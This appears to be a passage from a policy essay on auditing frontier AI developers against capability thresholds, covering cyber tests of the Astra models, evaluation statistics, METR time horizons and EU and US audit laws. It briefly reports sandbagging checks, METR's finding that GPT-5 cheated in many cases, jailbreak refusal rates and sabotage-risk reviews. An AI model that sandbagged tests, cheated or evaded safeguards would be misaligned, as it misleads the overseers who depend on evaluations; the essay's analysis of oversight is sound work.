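An auditor could check this figure against the developer's training records. But like the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users, it determines who has the extra duties, and it is a weak indicator of danger. Two models could use the same computing power and differ greatly in hacking ability because one was trained on far more code.

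### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic published the first major framework of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and all three have revised theirs since. Their 2025 versions covered different dangers:

| Company | Framework | Name for the thresholds | Main dangers covered in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability Thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research |
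| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | High and Critical | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Levels | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research |

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could have done using the tools available in 2021.

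For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways to reach the Critical threshold. In one, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In the other, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

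To apply a threshold like this, a developer has to interpret its wording, choose a test and a cut-off to represent it, get the model to show its full ability, and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. An outside test of OpenAI's models in late 2026 shows how much each step depends on judgement.

### The UK's cyber tests

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about its hardest simulated company network so far. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy. It built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

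Each of the three OpenAI models had to break in without human help:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had taken this view provisionally by 7 August, when it announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra.

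### What the words mean

AISI's result is about as clear as a test result can be, but someone still has to compare it with OpenAI's wording. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions in enough detail to attempt the comparison.

| Term in the threshold | Support from the test | Room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "end-to-end" | The models planned and completed the whole attack | A setup error gave them more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no passwords |
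| "novel" | With no planted route, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools | How original a strategy has to be |
| "hardened targets" | The network followed many standard defensive practices and had automated security controls | No security team was watching; the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users |
| Only a general goal | Nobody helped the models during the attack | Little |

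The word "hardened" matters most here. The Astra models met the criterion if it means a network that follows good practice. If it means a network that a competent team is actively defending, the test can't show whether the models met the criterion, because they never had to avoid detection. AISI and OpenAI chose the first reading, which is the natural and more cautious one. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have argued for the second.

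The evidence on OpenAI's other criterion is more mixed. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported that Astra had discovered two previously unknown flaws on its own and had combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. But the criterion requires success against "many" critical systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges Irregular classed as hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. Astra therefore looks less clearly Critical by this criterion than by the other, but it needs to meet only one.

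An auditor could check that the developer addressed every term in its threshold, said which criterion it relied on and didn't change the definition after seeing the results. The auditor could also compare the attack with published techniques to see whether it was new. Deciding whether an undefended network counts as "hardened" would still take judgement, but that question is much narrower than whether a platform has damaged civic discourse.

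The biological threshold is less definite. Suppose 60 novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that requires some of the same skills as making a pathogen. Of the 30 who use the model, 12 succeed, compared with 6 of the 30 who don't. The model appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43 points. Even a trial large enough to estimate the increase precisely at 20 points wouldn't establish whether that is "meaningful", or how well the harmless procedure represents the dangerous one.

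### Choosing a test and a cut-off

Thresholds usually describe what a model "can" do without specifying how often it must succeed. In an earlier AISI test, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the Anthropic model completed a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. Even at that success rate, an attacker who could try five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real company, though, the first failure might alert the defenders.

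A developer therefore has to choose a cut-off. In an invented example, a developer writes 20 hacking tasks and decides that its threshold is reached if the model can pass half of such tasks. The model passes 8 of the 20, or 40%.

That looks like a result below the threshold, but 20 tasks are only a small sample of all the tasks the developer might have written. A standard way of estimating the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

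(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed pass rate, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so the model's true pass rate could easily be above 50%. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would pass 8 or fewer of the 20 tasks about one time in four.

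The developer then needs a rule for what to do when it can't tell. Two reasonable rules give opposite answers:

| Rule | Threshold counts as reached with | Decision at 8 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached unless the test rules it out | 6 or more passes | Apply the safeguards |
| Not reached unless the test confirms it | 15 or more passes | No new safeguards |

Every score from 6 to 14 falls between the two rules. OpenAI's August statement that it could not "rule out" Critical ability follows the cautious rule. Anthropic did much the same in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. The Code of Practice requires developers to leave a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty but doesn't specify how large.

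More tasks would narrow the range. If the model passed 80 of 200 tasks, still 40%, the interval would be about 33% to 47%, and both rules would put the model below the threshold. But good tasks take a lot of expert time. AISI estimates that its 32-step attack would take a human 20 hours. Having one person attempt each of 200 tasks of that length once, for comparison, would take 4,000 hours of expert work.

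Statistical uncertainty was much less of a problem in the Zero Energy tests, where the same formula gives an interval of about 76% to 100% for 12 successes in 12 runs. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy, not how often it would succeed against hardened networks in general.

An auditor could check most of this. It could confirm that the developer fixed the cut-off and the rule for unclear results before running the test, scored every attempt correctly and kept the tasks out of the model's training data. It could also recalculate the interval. But it would have to use judgement to decide whether the tasks represent the danger well and whether 50% is a sensible cut-off.

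### Drawing out the model's full ability

A test score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. Testers can give the model more time, better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts, and they can remove the safety training that makes it refuse to hack. The developer in the example might raise the score from 8 to 13 of 20, which is above the cut-off, without changing the model, just by letting it use more tokens.

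AISI saw this effect when it tested Claude Mythos Preview with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget.

This makes success much easier to interpret than failure. GPT-6.2 Astra proved that it could break into Zero Energy by doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI, which calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

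A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to show that the model can't do something, which is harder than showing that it can. An auditor could therefore be fairly confident in agreeing that a model has crossed a threshold, but should be more cautious about agreeing that it hasn't. A finding that it hasn't is worth more commercially, because it spares the developer the cost of the safeguards.

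Some signs of a serious effort leave records that an auditor could examine:

- how many tokens and attempts the testers allowed
- which tools they gave the model
- whether they used a version without refusals, as AISI did
- whether the score had stopped rising before they stopped spending

The last of these comes closest to an objective test of whether the effort was enough. If doubling the budget from 50 million to 100 million tokens doesn't raise the score, a low score is much better evidence that the model lacks the capability than if the score is still climbing. But this covers only one kind of effort, and criminals with months to spend might find a way of using the model that the testers never considered.

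A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes how METR looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

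An auditor could repeat METR's review on a sample of the reasoning. The checklist is weaker evidence, for the same reason that interviews with platform managers are weaker evidence in DSA audits.

### Judging whether the safeguards suffice

Whether a model that has crossed a threshold is safe enough to develop or release depends on its safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. High models needed them before release, and Critical models needed them during development as well. "Sufficiently" has no defined pass mark, and neither does "effective" in Article 35 of the DSA.

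The Zero Energy tests provide no evidence on this point, because AISI ran them with the cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI tightened the limits on help with riskier cybersecurity work in the released version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It offers a more permissive version only to approved security users and monitors how they use it.

In August OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments, restricting network access, monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and pausing internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements. An auditor could check much of this. An accounting firm, for example, would be well suited to pick a week in September, list every job that ran on Astra and see whether any lacked monitoring or had network access it shouldn't have had.

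OpenAI tests its models on a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the set, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An auditor could confirm both figures by rerunning the set, but that wouldn't show whether the measures are strong enough.

But an attacker can keep trying. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 30 would have a 93% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI's monitoring might catch the attacker well before the thirtieth. However, a skilled attacker would write new jailbreaks that aren't in OpenAI's set. Estimating the probability of serious harm from the 91.5% figure requires assumptions about who the attackers are, how persistent they are and how well their targets defend themselves.

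Even with a perfect risk estimate, someone would have to decide what probability is acceptable. Two auditors could agree that a release carries a 1% chance of a major cyberattack within a year but disagree about whether OpenAI should go ahead, because one gives more weight to the defenders who would use the model to fix flaws.

### Tests that models outgrow

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. It expected the test to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI can still use the test to check whether other companies' models have caught up, but can now use it to compare the two Astra models only by their speed and cost.

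OpenAI also has no cyber threshold above Critical. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, it apparently needs at least one tier that its model hasn't reached, so it would have to define a higher tier and find a test for it.

METR reported a similar problem eleven days before AISI's results came out. It measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It can also use 80%, which gives a shorter horizon, so a developer that used this measure would again have to choose a cut-off.

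In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If hacking ability grew at the same pace, it would increase about 2.6-fold in the five months it took to build Zero Energy.

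The report's full title includes the claim that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried them, so human performance is no longer very useful as an upper reference point. Longer tasks cost more to create and to time. Computers also can't mark the answers to many of the tasks that matter most in AI research.

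The uncertainty is large compared with the differences in capability that matter for a threshold. In January, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more as models approached the limit of its tasks. Suppose a company set its threshold for automated AI research at a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and its model scored 27 hours. With a twofold error, the true figure could be anywhere from 13.5 to 54 hours. That range spans two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the current rate. The company could be unsure for half a year whether its models had crossed the threshold, and would probably have to make several release decisions in that time.

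An independent reanalysis suggests that the trend is more reliable than any single measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR treats the average human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on only a few successful attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The same adjustment would raise a score of 27 hours to roughly 35 to 40, almost enough to reach the invented threshold without any change in the model.

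Better access doesn't necessarily remove the doubt. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

AISI's and METR's results are consistent with each other. A threshold gives a clear answer when a model is far above or below it, as the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to be on Zero Energy. Near the threshold, the answer depends on the choice of tasks, the cut-off and the effort, so a developer has the most freedom there to choose the answer it prefers.

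### How thresholds compare with Article 34

Capability thresholds are still more definite than the DSA's duty to assess systemic risks. The table compares OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold with the duty to assess effects on civic discourse.

| Question | Critical cyber threshold | Civic discourse under Article 34 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | A model that can carry out a certain kind of attack | Any negative effect on public debate |
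| Which way is worse? | More successful attacks | People disagree |
| Can someone else repeat the test? | Yes, with access to the model and the network | Only once someone has chosen what to measure |
| Where is the line? | At "hardened" and "novel", which are debatable near the edges | The law draws none |
| What follows? | Stricter safeguards, which must be good enough | Measures that must be "effective" |

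The second row matters most. Two auditors may disagree about whether Zero Energy was hardened, but both will agree that a model that breaks into it every time is more dangerous than one that never does. The auditors in the earlier video platform example couldn't even agree on which outcome was worse.

The two are most alike in the last row. Both require a judgment about whether a company has reduced a risk enough, and neither gives a number for what counts as enough. A report that confirmed a model's rating and listed its safeguards could be accurate and still leave out what the public most wants to know, which is whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough.

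A threshold is also definite partly because it covers only what a model can do, which is easier to assess than a service's effects on society, the subject of Article 34. To assess a model's effects on society, an auditor would also have to estimate how many people would misuse it and how much damage they would do, and would run into many of the difficulties that DSA auditors faced.

Thresholds work best for narrow dangers with an obvious test, but Article 55 covers much more than those. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four named risks and the one closest to civic discourse. Companies disagree on whether it suits a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

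## Would audits against capability thresholds avoid the same weaknesses?

A definite threshold gives an auditor something clearer to check. But it doesn't determine who writes the threshold, who hires the auditor or how much the auditor may see, all of which contributed to the weak platform audits. Most current laws on frontier models also let the developer decide whether to have an outside audit at all.

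### What outside checking the law requires

| Rule | Status | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Developers must evaluate their models but may do it themselves |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories must have outside evaluators test their models, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
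| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Same as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year |

A developer that doesn't sign the Code can use other appropriate methods to show that it complies with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, get access to their models and order recalls.

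Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which contains the main duties of SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and describe how it approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds and the use of third parties. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though it could apparently meet the latter requirement by stating that it used none.

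New York nearly went further. The original RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit and a published report, and banned the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended law contains neither the audit and reporting requirements nor the ban, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

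Illinois became the first US state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law sets detailed requirements on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports.

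California has since begun to regulate the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws enacted on 9 September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. A register could keep out unqualified firms, but it doesn't oblige developers to hire an auditor.

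### The Code's conditions and exceptions

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets the most detailed rules on outside testing. Besides running its own tests, a developer must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, as well as good information security. If they need to see commercial secrets, they must also agree to keep them confidential.

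The evaluators must get adequate time, computing power and access. Where appropriate, this access includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

Four weeks is probably enough time to run an existing test. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, so 11 runs of that length, one after another, would take about 20 days. But the institute spent five months on the network, so four weeks is far too little time to develop a new test of that kind. An evaluator that arrives four weeks before a release will therefore depend on existing tests, perhaps ones the developer built.

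A developer can do without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. A negligible margin is allowed, as are minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

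Suppose the reference model scores 62% on a general test and 40% on a hacking test. A cheaper model that scores 60% and 39% could qualify for the exception, but a new flagship that scores 70% and 55% could not. The exception sensibly exempts mostly models that don't advance the frontier. However, a model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider tested it, unless there are other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

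The second exception applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators early and fails to appoint any. A public call open for 20 business days is the Code's example of a sufficient search. The developer must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

This exception is easier to abuse, because the developer judges which applicants are qualified. The developer has to justify to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, its use of either exception. That is a real check, but the public may not see the justification, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where necessary.

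Testing a model also covers less than auditing a company. Signatories must assess at least once a year whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they have followed them, but they can do this themselves. An outside evaluator might therefore confirm that a model has crossed a threshold without checking whether the developer then did what it had promised.

### Who writes the threshold and who can change it

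Frontier developers write their own thresholds under both the Code and SB 53. Illinois's auditors will check whether companies comply with "their own standards", according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The DSA's benchmark rule is similar, because auditors start from the platform's own measure of compliance.

Developers have more freedom than platforms to weaken their own commitments. If Facebook lengthened its 72-hour benchmark for complaints, the DSA's requirement to act "without undue delay" would still apply, and an auditor or a court could object that the new benchmark was too slow. A developer in California that deletes a commitment from its framework must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not itself require what the commitment did.

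Anthropic made such a change in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful competitors carried on, the world could end up less safe.

The argument is plausible, and Anthropic made the change publicly. But a company has the most reason to accept that argument when a model is close to a threshold and stopping would be expensive, which is also when outsiders most need it to keep its commitment.

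A compliance audit would not necessarily count such a change against the company. Suppose a developer promises in January to pause at a capability threshold, removes the promise in February and crosses the threshold in June without pausing. An auditor would find that the developer complied with the old framework until February and with the new one afterwards. The report could be positive throughout, even though the developer did what it had promised in January not to do.

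The auditor could make the report more informative by listing the date of the change alongside the dates of the developer's internal test results, and by comparing the published justification with the developer's records. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a justification that contradicted those records might break the law even if the change itself didn't.

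Some frameworks, including Meta's and OpenAI's, also define acceptable risk partly by comparison with models that other companies have released (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*). An auditor would then need to judge a rival's model and safeguards, but may know only what the rival has published about them.

The Code gives developers less freedom. A signatory must explain each change in a changelog and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the new framework within five business days. The framework must also remain "state-of-the-art" and keep risks "acceptable", and a developer can't remove these requirements by editing its own document. But these terms are about as vague as "reasonable, proportionate and effective" in the DSA, so the developer still writes the most definite parts of the standard.

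### Who chooses the reviewer

The developer also chooses and hires the reviewer. Illinois requires developers to retain their own auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Code, a developer appoints its evaluators and explains to the AI Office how they meet the qualification criteria. Those criteria include no equivalent of the DSA's ten-year limit on auditors or its ban on auditors selling related services to the client.

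Frontier AI auditors could fear losing a client even more than platform auditors do. The Code's lead drafters assumed that its rules on systemic risk would apply to only 5 to 15 developers. An evaluation firm with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left, while an accounting firm like EY has thousands of other clients. Homewood and colleagues make a similar point about small auditors, but add that companies often want a reviewer with a strong reputation, which gives reviewers a reason to be honest.

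Even a nonprofit evaluator that charges nothing needs the developer's permission to see confidential material. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), found that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. It also reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use confidential information. The lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of frontier developers.

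Control over publication matters most when a model is near a threshold. Suppose a competent evaluator is equally likely to put the model above or below the threshold. A developer that hired three evaluators, each reaching an independent result, would have an 87.5% chance of getting at least one favourable report. If it published only that one, readers could not know about the others.

The Code makes this harder by requiring developers to give the AI Office any available reports from their evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and by leaving evaluators in control of publishing their findings. It also provides for outsiders to test models after release, with free access and protection from retaliation. A developer can normally delay publication of the outsiders' findings by no more than 30 business days.

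A definite threshold helps here too, because other people can repeat the test. If an evaluator rated a model below the Critical threshold and a government institute then used it to break into a hardened network, the evaluator would have to explain the difference. Platform auditors had little reason to fear such a contradiction on the systemic risk duties, because nobody could show that "diligently" had an exact meaning. But this check works only if someone else can also test the model.

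Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms for hiring auditors, urgent work on other ways of paying them, and a body to supervise them, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would probably carry out frontier audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, though stricter supervision would also constrain those organisations.

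### Testing models and checking companies

Outside evaluators of frontier models already test the product, which platform auditors often failed to do. They can establish a model's hacking ability only by giving it something to hack, not by asking managers about it or reading meeting minutes.

This advantage largely disappears when the reviewer turns to the company's conduct. To learn whether a developer monitors its most dangerous model, a reviewer has to examine logs, speak to staff and inspect the systems. Homewood and colleagues set out three possible levels of review, and the differences between the first and the third are large:

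| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm with subject experts |
| Evidence | Published material, organisation charts and similar documents | Those documents, plus internal reports, interviews, code and monitoring systems |
| Criteria | The framework as written | A detailed list of checks derived from the framework |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | A summary of the results |
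| Effect of a failure | No delay to any action | Delay to certain actions until the company complies in key areas |

A minimalist review would tell the public less than the first DSA audits did. Even if its capability threshold were perfectly measurable, a developer could still commission such a review, and California and New York don't require it to commission any review.

Even a thorough reviewer may not get all the information it needs. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or don't want to delay a profitable release. A report showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could also help someone sue it for negligence, which gives the company a legal as well as a commercial reason to keep the review narrow.

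No single type of firm has all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high on compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and they rate specialist evaluators such as METR the other way round. A joint team could combine these skills, but allowing joint teams may not be enough to produce audits with technical depth. The DSA already allows consortia and subcontractors, and most platforms still hired an accounting firm as their auditor.

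Access has been worse for evaluators of frontier models than for platform auditors. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation gives DSA auditors a right to data, staff interviews and test environments, although many of them made little visible use of it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators of frontier models at the end of 2025 had only an ordinary user's access, and many reports left out important details of the method. The Code provides for much more access, but how much evaluators get will depend on what the developer considers "adequate" and "appropriate".

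Reviews of frontier models can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues found that most reviews were one-off and that companies often changed their systems without letting outsiders repeat the assessment. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true. For example, a conclusion about a model without internet access would expire when the developer connected it. A yearly audit like Illinois's could miss several new models between reports.

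### What outside reviews have found

Some reviewers with privileged access have still reported facts that a company might have preferred to leave out. METR, for example, reported that GPT-5 had cheated in many cases. It also admitted that its access to Anthropic had not been enough to determine how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and that admission is more useful than a confident conclusion based on weak evidence.

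Neither review overruled the developer, however, and the UK AI Security Institute supported OpenAI's own rating of its Astra models. The developers may have been right, but these cases can't show whether a reviewer would publicly contradict a developer that wanted to release a model. The UK institute is also a government body, so its willingness to publish is weak evidence of what an auditor hired by OpenAI would do.

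METR has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first to reach AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels and the best that existing practice has achieved. METR staff co-wrote the paper, so they are partly judging their own organisation.

At the second level, reviewers would see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant company deception. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Even if a threshold is exact, nobody can yet give strong assurance that a developer hasn't hidden something important about its model.

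There is better evidence that outside testing before a release improves safety. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. Platforms also fixed some faults after DSA audits, but their services had already been running with those faults for months.

### Withheld conclusions

A threshold alone wouldn't stop auditors from withholding conclusions during an investigation, since platform auditors did so even on some definite duties. It matters more whether the report has to judge compliance. An evaluator under the Code tests a model and doesn't have to decide whether the developer has complied with the AI Act. If a model breaks into a network in 12 out of 12 attempts, the Commission's files won't change that result, so an investigation gives the evaluator little reason to withhold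 it. But an auditor in Illinois has to assess compliance and could worry, as EY did, about contradicting a regulator.

Reviewers might also withhold a conclusion because a commitment is too vague. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about a model. Because the statement says "may", Anthropic could hardly break that commitment even if it consulted nobody.

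They suggest replacing such statements with rules for when the company must consult someone. They also want reviewers to list the commitments that need clearer wording before anyone can check them. That list would at least show readers where the framework was too vague, even if the reviewer couldn't reach a conclusion on those points.

### From vague risks to vague safeguards

Homewood and colleagues distinguish reviews of whether a company followed its framework (compliance reviews) from reviews of whether the framework and its implementation keep the risks low enough (adequacy reviews). Thresholds make compliance reviews much easier but have less effect on adequacy reviews.

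Suppose a framework requires monitoring of all internal work with any model above a threshold. An auditor checks a random sample of 200 jobs and finds that 6 ran without monitoring. That is a clear failure, and the auditor can estimate that 3% of all such jobs ran unmonitored. In the DSA audits, auditors gave clear grades more often on specific duties, such as telling people what had happened to their reports, than on the systemic risk duties. Audits against thresholds would probably give clear grades more often and contain more facts that readers could use.

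If all 200 jobs had monitoring, the company would pass, but the monitoring might still miss most attacks. The Code requires safeguards that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Appendix 3 requires evaluations to test this, for example by trying to trick the model into giving forbidden help. Outside evaluators who follow that appendix should produce evidence about how well the safeguards work, which is more than most DSA auditors offered on the systemic risk duties.

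Audits against capability thresholds would still lack a pass mark for "sufficiently robust". The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the AI Office.

The Code doesn't require the developer to give those criteria as numbers. It lets a developer estimate a risk either as ranges of probability and damage in euros or as a word such as "moderate". An auditor could examine the numbers by asking where each one came from and how the result would change if it were wrong. The auditor would have much less to examine in a rating of "moderate", as with TikTok's unexplained "Medium" rating for its remaining risk to fundamental rights.

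Auditors could then end up checking only procedure again. They might confirm that the developer ran its tests, compared the results with its thresholds, wrote a justification and had the right committee approve it. The safeguards could still be too weak. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's. But Mazars and other audit firms objected about the DSA that they have no authority to set the standard, and the same objection would apply here.

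Thresholds still narrow the disagreement to whether particular safeguards are strong enough against particular kinds of attack. Two auditors who disagreed about that could still specify what evidence would change their minds.

### ChatGPT's first DSA audit

OpenAI, a frontier developer, will soon have a DSA audit of its own. The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply four months after OpenAI received notice, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The first audited period starts then too, under Article 3(3) of the Delegated Regulation, available on EUR-Lex.

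If OpenAI received the notification on the day of the designation, the audited period starts on about 31 December 2026 and the report is due by about 31 December 2027. The exact date depends on when OpenAI acknowledged receipt. The Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April 2023, and their acknowledgement dates put their deadlines between 28 August and 4 September 2024, according to a Commission explanation that IEU Monitoring appears to have reposted. A similar delay of three to ten days would move ChatGPT's deadline to early January 2028. OpenAI would then have up to three months to publish the report, so the public might not see it until April 2028.

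The auditor will have to assess ChatGPT against the same systemic risk duties that were so hard to audit on social media, which cover effects on minors, mental well-being and elections, among other risks. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking will help little with most of these. OpenAI will also supply the benchmarks for the audit.

In some ways ChatGPT will be easier to audit than a video feed. An auditor could pose as a 15-year-old in distress, send 1,000 messages and record the replies. If 30 replies encouraged self-harm, the auditor could estimate the rate for messages of that kind at 3%, give or take about one percentage point, and repeat the test the next year.

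In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the designation to have far-reaching implications, but think many of the questions it raises will be answered only as the Commission begins supervising the service. One practical question is how much of the underlying model the auditor will examine, since the Commission designated a service, whereas the AI Act and its Code regulate the model.

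Illinois's audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, within days of the deadline for ChatGPT's first DSA report. OpenAI will then need an audit of ChatGPT against the EU's open-ended duties and an audit of the company against a safety framework it wrote itself. The same firm might do both.
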